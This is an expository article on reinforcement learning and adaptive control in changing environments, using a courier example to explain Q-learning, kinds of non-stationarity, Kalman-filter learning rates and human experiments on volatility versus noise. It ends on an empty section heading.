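# Reinforcement learning and adaptive control as models of decision-making in changing environments

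## Environments, policies and controllers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Adaptive control is a branch of engineering that studies controllers that adjust their own parameters while running, because engineers only partly know the machine being controlled or because the machine changes. In both fields, a decision-maker repeatedly acts and observes what follows in an environment whose rules it does not fully know and which may change. The environment is everything outside the decision-maker that responds to its actions with observations and rewards.

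Adaptive control is older than reinforcement learning. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace adaptive control to the autopilots of the 1950s, when fast aircraft met such a wide range of operating conditions that an autopilot with constant settings might have worked for only a small part of it. Reinforcement learning developed in the 1980s from computer science and the study of animal learning. According to Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto began with the problem of a mouse exploring a maze.

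A small example is enough to introduce the ideas. A courier delivers one parcel a day by either of two routes. The parcel arrives on time with probability 0.8 on the better route and 0.3 on the other. The courier does not know which route is better, sees only the result of the route taken each day, and cannot rule out that the two probabilities will swap at some point.

### The Markov decision process

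Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities p(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history does not help predict what comes next. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions based on what the decision-maker has observed.

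The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it earns on average from a given starting state:

V^π(s) = average of ( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ), starting in s and following π

The best attainable value, V, satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') }, where the sum runs over all next states s'

In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

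Suppose that the courier earns 1 for a punctual parcel and 0 for a late one, that γ is 0.9, and that the good route is known and never changes. Yesterday's delivery has no effect on today's roads, so there is only one state. Taking the good route for ever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, which satisfies the Bellman equation, 8 = 0.8 + 0.9 × 8. Taking the bad route for ever is worth 3. Taking the bad route today and the good one from tomorrow on is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5. Choosing the bad route once therefore lowers the value by 0.5, while choosing it every day lowers the value by 5.

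Anyone who knows p and r can solve the Bellman equation by dynamic programming, a family of methods that break a long decision problem into one-step problems. These methods work well on small problems, but the number of states multiplies with every variable in the description, so ten variables with ten levels each make ten billion states. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. The more basic problem is that the courier does not know p or r.

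### Learning without the rules

Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, presented reinforcement learning as dynamic programming done incrementally, from experience. His best-known method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s,a) for every pair of state and action: an estimate of the discounted reward for taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. (The 7.5 above is such a number, for the bad route.) After each step the learner compares its old estimate with the reward that it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and moves the estimate a fraction α of the way:

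Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α { r + γ max over b of Q(s',b) − Q(s,a) }

The expression in braces is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate. All other entries in the table stay as they were.

Suppose both of the courier's estimates start at 0, with α = 0.1, and the courier tries the bad route first and happens to arrive on time. Its estimate rises to 0.1. The next day the courier takes it again and is late, so the new target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the estimate falls to 0.099. Each further late delivery lowers the estimate by another 1%, so it never reaches 0, which is still the good route's estimate. A courier who always picks the route with the higher estimate will therefore never try the good one.

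A learner exploits what it knows when it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, but it may then never discover that another action is better. It can find out by sometimes trying the other actions, which is called exploration, but it loses some reward in doing so.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 under certain conditions, which matter when the environment changes. The rewards must be bounded. The learner must keep a separate table entry for each state-action pair and try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A constant rate of 0.1 does not meet this last condition, but the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … does. Its sum grows without limit, so the learner can recover from any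 starting error, and its squares shrink fast enough for the noise to die out.

Their proof uses an imaginary card game, which shows where the argument needs a fixed environment. Each card records one step of experience, with its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. To simulate an action, a player digs down from the newest card to one that matches, replays it with probability equal to its learning rate, and otherwise keeps digging. The learner's current estimates are exactly the optimal values for this game, and the game comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows, but only if every card comes from the same rules. If the courier's routes swap halfway up the deck, the game accurately models a mixture of the city before and after the swap, and with learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, the old cards count as much as the new ones.

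### The control loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system under control, and the controller is the device that chooses its inputs, which does the job of a policy. Feedback means the controller observes what the plant does and chooses the next input accordingly. The tracking error is the difference between what the plant does and what it should do. A disturbance is anything other than the controller's inputs that affects the plant, such as wind against an aircraft.

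Take a plant whose deviation s from its target follows

s' = 1.2s + a + noise

Without control, the deviation s grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, from 10 to 12 to 14.4. Engineers could prepare a fixed series of inputs in advance (open-loop control), but these would not account for later disturbances. A feedback rule such as a = −0.7s instead sets each input according to the current deviation. Any deviation, whatever its source, then shrinks by half at each step, apart from the noise. If the plant ages and the growth factor rises from 1.2 to 1.8, the same controller leaves a factor of 1.1, so every deviation grows by a tenth per step. An adaptive controller would use the errors it observes to change the 0.7. It is hard to determine whether it can do so without destabilizing the loop, and much of the theory of adaptive control consists of the conditions under which it can.

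Reinforcement learning and control describe the same dynamics in different notation. In reinforcement learning, the next state is drawn from a distribution, s' ~ p(s,a), while in control it is the output of a function plus a disturbance, s' = f(s,a) + noise. Suppose s' is 1 when the courier's parcel is on time and 0 when it is late, and a computer picks a random number w, uniform between 0 and 1. It sets s' to 1 when w is below 0.8 on the good route, or below 0.3 on the other. The function is deterministic because all the randomness comes from w, and the probabilities are the same as in the original problem. In Powell's general translation, p(s'|s,a) is the probability that f(s,a,w) equals s'.

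When the noise is added at the end, f is the average outcome for the chosen route. For the good route f is 0.8, and the noise is +0.2 on a punctual day and −0.8 on a late one, which averages to zero. For the other route f is 0.3, and the noise is +0.7 or −0.3. So the noise depends on the action, whereas engineers usually have in mind something like wind, which blows the same whatever the pilot does. Powell therefore treats additive noise as a special case. In his example, a warehouse's stock cannot fall below zero, so the random demand enters inside the formula max(0, stock + order − demand) rather than being added at the end.

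Powell goes further and argues that reinforcement learning should replace its notation with the engineers'. He points out that anyone who simulates a problem has to write down f and w anyway, while a full table of transition probabilities can almost never be computed. This argument is fair for simulators but weaker for a learner on real roads, since Q-learning uses neither f nor p and only needs to observe the next state.

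### A common root and two cultures

Both fields rest on dynamic programming. Control engineers minimise a cost-to-go J, while reinforcement learners maximise a value V, so J = −V if rewards are negative costs. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning reduces to stochastic optimal control when the dynamics are known and the states and actions are continuous. In the best-understood case, a linear plant with quadratic costs, dynamic programming yields a policy that multiplies the deviation by a constant (a matrix, when there are several variables), the same form as −0.7s above. Bellman's framework also included learning. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that in 1959 he and Robert Kalaba distinguished deterministic, stochastic and adaptive control processes, and reserved "adaptive" for problems in which the designer knows very little about the dynamics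 or even the noise statistics.

The fields nonetheless pursued different goals. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, observed that nearly all adaptive control dealt with tracking, in which the controller follows a supplied trajectory. The designer of a walking robot may be unable to specify in advance how each limb should move, but can easily specify that the robot should go forward without falling over. They offered reinforcement learning as the adaptive method for such problems. They called it "direct" because Q-learning needs no model of the plant, whereas an indirect method first estimates a model and then computes the controls from it. Skipping the model mainly saves computation, because recomputing optimal controls for a nonlinear plant at every step takes a great deal of it.

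A difference over what counts as success has lasted longer. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attribute it to where each field does its work. Reinforcement learning researchers developed their methods in simulators, where a program can fail millions of times without doing damage, and they judge a method by the reward it collects on standard benchmarks. Control engineers are responsible for physical plants. They want a proof that the control loop will stay stable and within its safety limits, and for them "optimality is often a luxury"; many published designs are optimal in theory but too fragile to use. Reinforcement learning also has proofs, such as Watkins and Dayan's theorem, but that theorem covers only tables, and Vernade and colleagues concede that the standard algorithms that use neural networks instead still lack such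 guarantees. They also see the two fields converging, as control engineers take up learning and reinforcement learning researchers take up safety.

### Three ways of not knowing the rules

"Unknown environment" can mean several things, and a method that copes with one may fail at another.

The rules may be fixed but unknown. In that case the same route is always the best one for the courier, who only has to find out which it is. The Q-learning theorem applies to this setting. Because old evidence stays valid, a courier who has explored enough can stop exploring.

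The rules may also change regardless of what the courier does, as when roadworks begin and the two routes swap. Annaswamy and Fradkov list ageing, anomalies and changes in the surroundings among the reasons why engineers never fully know a plant. Vernade and colleagues tested such a change on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot commonly used as a benchmark. A reinforcement learning program learned to make it run in about 200,000 training steps, and the researchers then deployed the policy without further learning. Partway through the deployment, they halved the friction in all six joints, as lubrication might. The gait was still right, but performance fell sharply because the policy was applying forces that suited the stiffer joints. The robot ran well again when they added an adaptive controller beneath the policy to correct the forces while the policy set the target angles. This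 result covers one simulated robot and one kind of change, and they did not compare the controller with letting the policy keep learning. They also had to alter the controller to make it work on such a nonlinear robot, so it lost its theoretical guarantees.

Finally, the learner's own behaviour may change the rules. If the courier's firm sends its whole fleet down whichever route looks good, the fleet may clog that route and make it the bad one. Powell mentions a commercial version in which a seller's price affects how the market behaves. Actions in a Markov decision process always affect the state, but the fleet's policy also changes the on-time probabilities, at least for a learner whose description of the state leaves out the traffic.

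The courier can't easily tell these cases apart. Three late parcels in a row have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008 on the good route and 0.7³ = 0.343 on the other, so they are strong evidence that the courier is now on the wrong route. But the late parcels alone don't show whether the route was wrong from the start, became worse last week, or became worse because the courier's firm kept using it.

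## What it means for an environment to change

*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a Markov decision process as stationary if the probabilities p(s',r|s,a) of the next state and reward, given the current state and action, stay the same over time, and as non-stationary otherwise. Outcomes can therefore vary in a stationary environment. For example, a courier's parcel may arrive on time on Monday and late on Tuesday even if the probability of a delay is the same on both days.

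Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that probability theory uses "stationary" in a different sense. A random process is strictly stationary if its statistics are the same no matter when observation begins. An environment whose rules stay fixed can still produce a process that is not stationary in this sense. Without control, the unstable plant s' = 1.2s + a + noise moves ever further from its target, so the statistics of its readings change even though its growth factor stays at 1.2. Similarly, a courier's record improves over the weeks as they learn, even in a city where nothing changes. A trend in the data is therefore not enough to show that the environment has changed.

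Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, represents a changing environment as a family of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, and change points T₁ < T₂ < … at which one process replaces another. If there are no change points, the problem is stationary. If every step is a change point, the learner makes only one observation before the process changes again.

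### Putting the change into the state

Suppose the courier's routes, A and B, swap for good on day 100. Taking route A leads to a punctual parcel with probability 0.8 on day 99 but 0.3 on day 100, so the environment is non-stationary. If the description of the state includes the date, however, the environment is stationary, even though the city is the same. The rule "on route A the probability is 0.8 before day 100 and 0.3 from then on" never changes, and the date always advances from t to t + 1.

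Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, state that a changing environment can be redescribed as an unchanging one by including time in the state. If the transition probabilities depend on time, p(s'|s,a,t), one can define a larger state ŝ = (s,t), and the probabilities p(ŝ'|ŝ,a) no longer depend separately on time. The same substitution works for rewards and for any other change, so whether an environment is non-stationary depends on what counts as the state. This is usually what the learner can observe and represent.

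Khetarpal and colleagues also claim the converse, that any environment with hidden parts can be treated as non-stationary, because an observation and a time step together identify the full state. This seems right only within a single run, where the hidden parts have one value at each time step. In another run, they might have a different value at the same time step.

The rewriting makes learning harder and requires more storage. The Q-learning theorem requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, but each date comes only once. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that a stationary process with N states and no actions needs one N × N table of transition probabilities, while a non-stationary process lasting T steps needs T of them. With ten states and daily steps, a year takes 36,500 numbers instead of 100, and the learner would have to estimate each day's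 100 numbers from a single transition. The courier has a calendar, but knowing that today is day 100 doesn't help someone who has never seen the roads on day 100.

Adding other variables to the state creates far fewer new states than adding the date. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi driver whose traffic and demand vary with the rush hours. Adding the hour of the day multiplies the number of states by 24, but they all recur the next day, so experience accumulates. If the rules depend on the last k states, the current state can include those too. With two possible outcomes a day and k = 10, there are 1,024 states, which is a lot for a courier but still finite. Expanding the state therefore helps when the added variable captures some regularity in the change, which the date alone does not.

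### Hidden modes

Often the variable that would explain the change recurs, but the learner can't see it. A partially observable Markov decision process covers this case. It extends the ordinary process with a set of observations o and the probabilities x(o|s) of observing o in state s. The learner sees only o and has to infer the state from its history.

In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang proposed a narrower model for environments that switch among a few conditions. Their hidden-mode Markov decision process has several modes, each an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and actions. The learner sees the state but not the mode, and the mode switches with fixed probabilities regardless of what the learner does. Their example is an elevator with a morning rush-hour mode, an evening one and a quiet one. An emergency meeting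 may change the mode, and the controller can only infer the change from the calls that come in.

For the courier, let route A be the good one in mode 1 and route B in mode 2, and let the mode switch each night with probability 0.01. All the numbers are constant, so the mode and the state together follow stationary rules. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, such a combined process has an invariant distribution, which here means that each mode accounts for half of the days in the long run. A learner that remembers both modes can reuse what it learned about a mode when that mode returns. Choi and colleagues contrast this with learners that only track slow change and must start from scratch even if the environment returns to an earlier condition.

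With N states, M modes and K actions, a general partially observable model treats every pair of mode and state as one hidden state, giving MN hidden states and M²N²K transition probabilities. The hidden-mode model needs only N²MK + M², because the switching does not depend on the state or the action. Choi and colleagues compared the two on a simulated road where traffic from two directions shared one lane. With 8 states, 3 traffic modes and 2 actions, the general model had 24 hidden states and 1,152 probabilities, against 393 probabilities for the hidden-mode model. The hidden-mode model needed substantially less data to become accurate, and it ran much faster. It could also handle problems with several hundred states and a few modes, which the general method could not finish in a reasonable time. The comparison somewhat favours the hidden-mode model, since the simulated road had exactly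 the structure it assumes and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of modes. They also did not address how the learner should act while it is still learning the model.

### Kinds of change

Choi et al. and Khetarpal et al. agree that nothing can learn in an environment that changes without any regularity. The usual classifications of change are best read as lists of regularities a learner might rely on.

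One such regularity is the pace. With change points, the rules are constant for a while and then jump by any amount. With drift, they move a little all the time, and the usual way to make "a little" exact is a Lipschitz condition:

|f(i,t) − f(i,t')| < C |t − t'|

Here f(i,t) is any part of the rules, such as the on-time probability of route i on day t, and C is a constant that limits how fast it changes. If C is 0.01 per day, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 takes more than 50 days, and a delivery made ten days ago had an on-time probability within 0.1 of today's. If the probability instead changes abruptly at change points, even yesterday's delivery may be useless for estimating today's probability, but every delivery since the last change point is as useful as one made today.

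Change may also continue in one direction, like wear on a machine, or earlier conditions may return. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models drift as a hidden parameter that changes gradually and may return to earlier values. Whether conditions recur affects what a learner should keep. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys systems that keep their parameters fixed and adapt only through a stored record of recent experience. In these systems, an old entry can be useful, then misleading, then useful again when the earlier conditions return, so permanently deleting it may be a mistake.

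Changes also differ in scope, Khetarpal and colleagues' term for which part of the environment changes. The courier's rewards change if the firm starts to pay for early delivery instead of punctual delivery. The transitions change if roadworks make the faster route the slower one. The observations change if the customer's clock begins to run fast, so that the customer records punctual parcels as late. The available actions change if a bridge closes. Roadworks and a fast clock can produce the same run of bad results, but switching routes helps only if the cause is roadworks.

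Most research deals with changes in rewards and transitions. Wibowo and colleagues add another possibility, a fault between decision and execution, as when a motor delivers less force than the controller commanded. They ran three standard reinforcement learning algorithms in a small grid world and changed one component at a time. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed, and none did best throughout. None of the published studies they selected for comparison had tested changes in observations or in the execution of actions. A grid world is a very simple setting, but the result makes a claim of "robustness to non-stationarity" hard to interpret unless it specifies which component changed.

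Finally, Khetarpal and colleagues classify change by its cause. They call change passive if it happens regardless of what the agent does, like the roadworks, active if the agent causes it, like the clogged route, and hybrid if it has both kinds of cause. In a model with modes z, passive change follows p(z'|z), while active change follows p(z'|s,a,z), so the agent can influence it, intentionally or not. By their account, a clear majority of experiments assume passive change, although hybrid change seems closest to many real applications.

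### Three coins and a large city

The courier's problem is a bandit, a choice among options that give random rewards, with no state for the choice to affect. Researchers usually call a bandit non-stationary when its reward distribution changes. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) show in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* that, under this definition, the same bandit can be both stationary and non-stationary.

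Whether a reward distribution changes depends on how one describes the process that generates the rewards, and several descriptions can fit the same rewards. Suppose a dealer has a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin and picks one at random before every toss. If the reward distribution is that of the coin in the dealer's hand, it changes on about half of the tosses. If it is the distribution of results over the dealer's random choices, it is always half heads and half tails. A player who sees only the results could never tell this game from tosses of one fair coin. One could even assign each toss a distribution that puts all its weight on the actual result, and then the distribution for an ordinary fair coin would change whenever the result differed from the previous one.

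Liu and colleagues therefore define stationarity by the rewards alone. A bandit is stationary if, for any series of actions, the joint probabilities of the resulting rewards are the same whichever distinct time steps the actions are assigned to.

To test this, suppose the dealer picks a coin at random before the first toss and, before each later toss, picks again at random with probability q. Two tosses n apart then match with probability ½ + ½(1 − q)ⁿ.

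| The dealer's coin | q | Match, 1 toss apart | Match, 10 tosses apart | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown but fixed | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stationary |
| Switches now and then | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | Non-stationary |
| Picked afresh every toss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stationary |

With the fixed coin, a player's forecast of heads jumps from 0.5 to 0 or 1 after a single toss, but only the player's information has changed. Each run is all heads or all tails, even though heads and tails would be evenly mixed across many runs. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) treats this property, non-ergodicity, as distinct from non-stationarity, since the probability law stays the same throughout.

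The switching coin is strictly stationary in the sense of probability theory, because the chance that two tosses match depends only on the gap between them, not on when they happen. Its rules are also constant if the state includes which coin the dealer is holding. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, however, it is non-stationary. This is the most useful of the three classifications for a learner, because recent tosses are a better guide to the next one than old tosses are. In a bandit that is stationary in their sense, a result's age does not affect its value as evidence.

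The choice of definition also affects how algorithms behave. Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 0.8, and the other pays 1 whenever the dealer's coin shows heads, with q = 0.9. Even right after a head, the chance of another is only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the coin is never worth choosing. Thompson sampling, a common method, draws a possible value for each option from the learner's current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. Liu and colleagues show that several versions adapted to changing environments would choose the coin at least 45% of the time. They keep choosing it to learn which coin the dealer is holding, but that information is mostly out of date by the next toss.

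Their definition covers only bandits whose rewards evolve regardless of what the learner does, so it does not apply to the clogged route or to a plant.

It is also hard to apply to a world that is fixed but too large to model. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that most of the change people experience is of this kind, because they live in a huge environment among many others whose behaviour shifts for reasons they cannot see. A cause missing from the model can look like change or like noise, depending on how long it lasts. If the school term slows route A for twelve weeks, deliveries made around the same time resemble one another, as with the switching coin. If a chance run of red lights delays one parcel, the effect is gone the next day, and the courier sees only a somewhat lower constant probability.

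More observation would not necessarily solve the problem. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the city make more than a billion states, and a courier whose table has room for a thousand must group many of them together. The on-time probability of each group then depends on which of its states are common that month, so the environment changes relative to the table even if the courier can see everything. The big world hypothesis holds that the world always exceeds what an agent can represent, which would put every learner in this position.

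## How quickly a learner should discard old evidence

In a changing environment, a learner has to give old results less weight than new ones, and the learning rate α sets how fast their weight falls. Its effect is easiest to see in the delta rule, a simpler relative of Q-learning's update that has no later rewards to discount:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

### Averaging and forgetting

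Suppose the courier's first four deliveries on route A are punctual, late, punctual and punctual, coded as 1, 0, 1, 1. If the learning rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the estimates are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. Each is the average of the outcomes so far. In general, if the old estimate is the average of n − 1 outcomes, a learning rate of 1/n turns it into the average of all n. Every outcome then has a weight of 1/n, however old it is.

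A constant rate weights outcomes by how recent they are. Substituting the rule into itself gives an outcome that is k steps old a weight of

α(1 − α)^k

With α = 0.1, today's delivery has a weight of 0.1, yesterday's 0.09, last week's 0.048 and last month's 0.004.

Suppose that route A is punctual with probability 0.8 for 100 days, after which the probability falls to 0.3. If the courier stays on route A and uses the plain average, the estimate is still about 0.55 after another 100 days, and it comes within 0.05 of the new value only 900 days after the change. With a constant rate of 0.1, this takes 22 days. However, a constant rate keeps the estimate fluctuating even when the route doesn't change. If the probability stays at 0.8, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.09, whereas the plain average is typically off by 0.04 after 100 deliveries and keeps improving.

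The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires learning rates that shrink towards zero, so a learner that meets its conditions responds less and less to change. With rates of 1/n, the time needed to recover from a change grows in proportion to the learner's experience. A courier with 100 days of experience would need 900 days to recover, and one with 1,000 days would need 9,000. If the probability on route A alternates between 0.8 and 0.3 every 100 days, the estimate ends up near 0.55, which is always about 0.25 away from the true probability.

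### The best rate for a drifting quantity

The best constant learning rate depends on how fast the quantity changes and how noisy the observations are. Suppose the courier wants to know the typical journey time on a route. Each night the typical time changes by a random step with mean 0 and variance q, so it follows a random walk. Each day's journey time differs from the typical time by random noise with variance r. The variance q measures volatility, and r measures observation noise.

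If q and r are known and both kinds of randomness follow the bell curve, the best possible estimates come from the Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering for tracking a moving quantity. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, take it as the starting point for a model of human learning. The filter keeps an estimate and a variance w, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Each day has three steps:

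1. The typical time may have moved overnight, so the uncertainty grows from w to p = w + q.
2. The learner observes a journey and applies the delta rule with a rate of p/(p + r). The rate is high if the old estimate is uncertain compared with the observation.
3. The observation reduces the uncertainty to pr/(p + r).

After enough days, the growth in the first step and the reduction in the third cancel out, and p stays the same from one day to the next. Then

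p = pr/(p + r) + q

Multiplying both sides by p + r and simplifying gives p² = qp + qr, a quadratic equation with the positive solution

p = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2, and the best rate is α = p/(p + r)

With r = 1 and q = 0.01, p is about 0.105 and the best rate is about 0.095. With r = 1 and q = 1, p is about 1.62 and the best rate is about 0.62. The best rate depends only on the ratio of q to r. If journeys typically vary by 10 minutes around a typical time that moves by about 1 minute a day, the ratio is 1²/10², or 0.01, and a journey 20 minutes longer than expected should raise the estimate by 1.9 minutes. If the typical time moves by about 10 minutes a day, the same journey should raise it by 12.4 minutes.

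When q is 0, the best learning rate keeps shrinking. If the learner starts with no knowledge of the quantity, the rates are exactly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the Kalman filter for a quantity that never changes is the plain average of the observations. When q is small compared with r, the best rate is close to √(q/r), so quadrupling the volatility q only doubles the rate.

Using the wrong rate can be costly. For any constant rate α, the average squared error of the estimate just before each observation is (α²r + q)/(α(2 − α)). With r = 1 this gives:

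| Volatility q | Error with a rate of 0.095 | Error with a rate of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 5.57 | 1.62 |

The learner that discards old evidence too quickly for a slowly changing environment has more than four times the minimum possible error, and the one that discards it too slowly for a rapidly changing environment has more than three times the minimum.

These rates are best only if q and r stay the same and the quantity moves as a random walk. If the quantity instead stays fixed between change points, no constant rate is ideal, because the learner should average over many observations while nothing changes and discard almost all earlier evidence once the quantity jumps.

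### One surprise with two possible causes

A higher q raises the best learning rate, and a higher r lowers it. But a learner that doesn't know q and r sees only that its predictions have become worse, and an increase in either could be the cause. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the example of a slow drive to work. The driver should take the same road tomorrow if the delay came from a broken-down lorry, but consider another road if roadworks have begun.

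One slow drive can't settle the question, but a series of them can. The change in journey time from one day to the next has variance q + 2r, so volatility and noise both increase it. The covariance between one day's change and the next day's is −r, which depends only on noise. Compare two routes:

- On the first, q = 0.02 and r = 1.49. The day-to-day changes have a variance of 3, and successive changes have a correlation of −0.50.
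- On the second, q = 2.8 and r = 0.1. The variance is again 3, but the correlation is −0.03.

A sudden increase tends to reverse the next day on the first route, because it is mostly noise, but tends to last on the second. The routes look equally unpredictable from one day to the next, yet the best learning rate is 0.11 on the first and 0.97 on the second.

Piray and Daw make the same point using the correlation between successive observations, which volatility raises and noise (which they call stochasticity) lowers. Their model estimates both at once, and the more of a surprise it attributes to one, the less it attributes to the other. If the part that estimates noise is damaged, the model treats noise as change and learns too fast. Damage to the part that estimates volatility causes the opposite error, and the model learns too slowly. Piray and Daw suggest that the first fault underlies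 some features of anxiety, and that the second explains some effects of damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and learning. The damaged models reproduced patterns from earlier experiments, so these explanations are possible, but other faults might produce the same patterns.

It also creates a problem for experiments that vary only volatility. If patients and healthy volunteers differ in such an experiment, the patients may be misjudging either volatility or noise, and researchers can't tell which from the data.

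### Learning rates in stable and volatile blocks

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people learn faster when the world is more volatile. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth if it was correct, and these amounts varied at random. In the 120-trial stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the 170-trial volatile phase, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but which colour this was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants did the volatile phase first.

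The researchers fitted a delta rule to each person's choices in the later part of each phase. The fitted learning rates were higher in the volatile phase (p < 0.005). The researchers also gave the same outcomes to an ideal Bayesian learner, a program that estimates the probability, its volatility and how much that volatility varies. The program's learning rates were within one standard error of the human averages.

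In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner. When they saw an outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, rose with the ideal learner's estimate of volatility. The difference in learning rates was only a trend in this experiment, perhaps because there were just 120 trials.

Other experiments have found the same effect of volatility. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, mean learning rates were 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low and 0.75 with high. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, people played a game with two casinos, one stable and one volatile. They used higher rates in the volatile casino even when the game switched between the two at random from trial to trial, and a second experiment with 51 people found the same result. Participants had apparently learned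 which rate suited each casino, since they could not have worked it out from the last few outcomes alone.

This evidence does not show that people can tell volatility from noise. Behrens and colleagues used outcomes that were either right or wrong, and the noise in such outcomes depends only on their probability, so they could not vary the noise without changing the probability too.

### Jumps in a noisy quantity

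Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, started from the idea that a surprising outcome should have more influence if it results from a fundamental change in the environment. Piray and Daw describe this line of experiments as ones in which people predict a number that varies randomly around a hidden mean. The mean occasionally jumps, and the amount of noise differs between blocks.

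*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* sets out a version of the model for numbers between 0 and 300. It is a delta rule whose rate changes on every trial:

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here Ω is the probability that a change point has just occurred, given the latest number, and τ measures how uncertain the learner still is about the mean. If a change point is certain, Ω is 1 and the learner adopts the new number as its estimate. If a change point is impossible, Ω is 0 and the learning rate is τ.

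To find Ω, the model compares how likely the latest number would be after a jump, when any number from 0 to 300 is equally likely, with how likely it would be without one. It also accounts for the hazard rate, the probability of a jump on any trial. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1, τ is 0.1, and predictions are normally off by about 20. The learning rate is then 0.21 after an error of 40, 0.66 after an error of 60 and 0.98 after an error of 80. If predictions are normally off by about 40 instead, an error of 60 is unremarkable and the learning rate is only 0.19.

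People in these experiments behaved similarly. Piray and Daw report that participants' learning rates rose after jumps, increased with the size of the error and were lower in the noisier blocks. A learner that treated all surprise as a sign of volatility would have raised its learning rate in the noisier blocks. But jumps are easier to tell from noise than gradual drift is, so these tasks made the distinction comparatively easy.

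### Varying volatility and noise together

Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, set a harder test. They asked 223 people, recruited online, to move a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by an unseen bird. The bird moved in a random walk, and wind blew the bags off course. Participants knew about both the bird and the wind, but not how strong either effect was. Each person played four blocks, which combined two levels of volatility (variances of 4 and 49) with two levels of noise (16 and 64). The formula for the steady-state rate gives these ideal values:

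| | Light wind (r = 16) | Strong wind (r = 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady bird (q = 4) | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Restless bird (q = 49) | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The researchers could measure the learning rate directly by dividing how far a person moved the bucket by how far it had just missed. On average, people had higher rates with the restless birds and lower rates in strong wind, as they should. They also tended to move the bucket too far, especially with the steady birds.

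Participants varied a lot around the averages. About 35% lowered their learning rate when volatility rose, and almost 30% raised it when noise rose. Some of these reversals may be measurement error, but people who responded the wrong way to volatility also did worse at the task, which suggests that some of them were misjudging the cause.

In the preprint *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,532 people and found the same two average effects. With a sample this large, even modest effects are statistically clear. Judging by the reported statistics, the average effect of volatility was only about a fifth of the standard deviation between people, and that of noise was a little under half of it. They found both effects again in 723 people who played two games with yes-or-no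 outcomes.

Fang and Piray also looked for people who seemed blind to one cause. By their criteria, 349 participants mistook noise for change and 315 mistook change for noise. The first group had relatively more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and the second relatively more of gambling and other compulsive behaviour. This fits the 2021 proposal about anxiety, but the evidence is weak. More than half of the sample fit neither of these groups nor the group that responded correctly to both causes. Across the whole sample, how people responded to noise was unrelated to either set of symptoms, though people who were more anxious had higher learning rates overall.

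### A disagreement about noise

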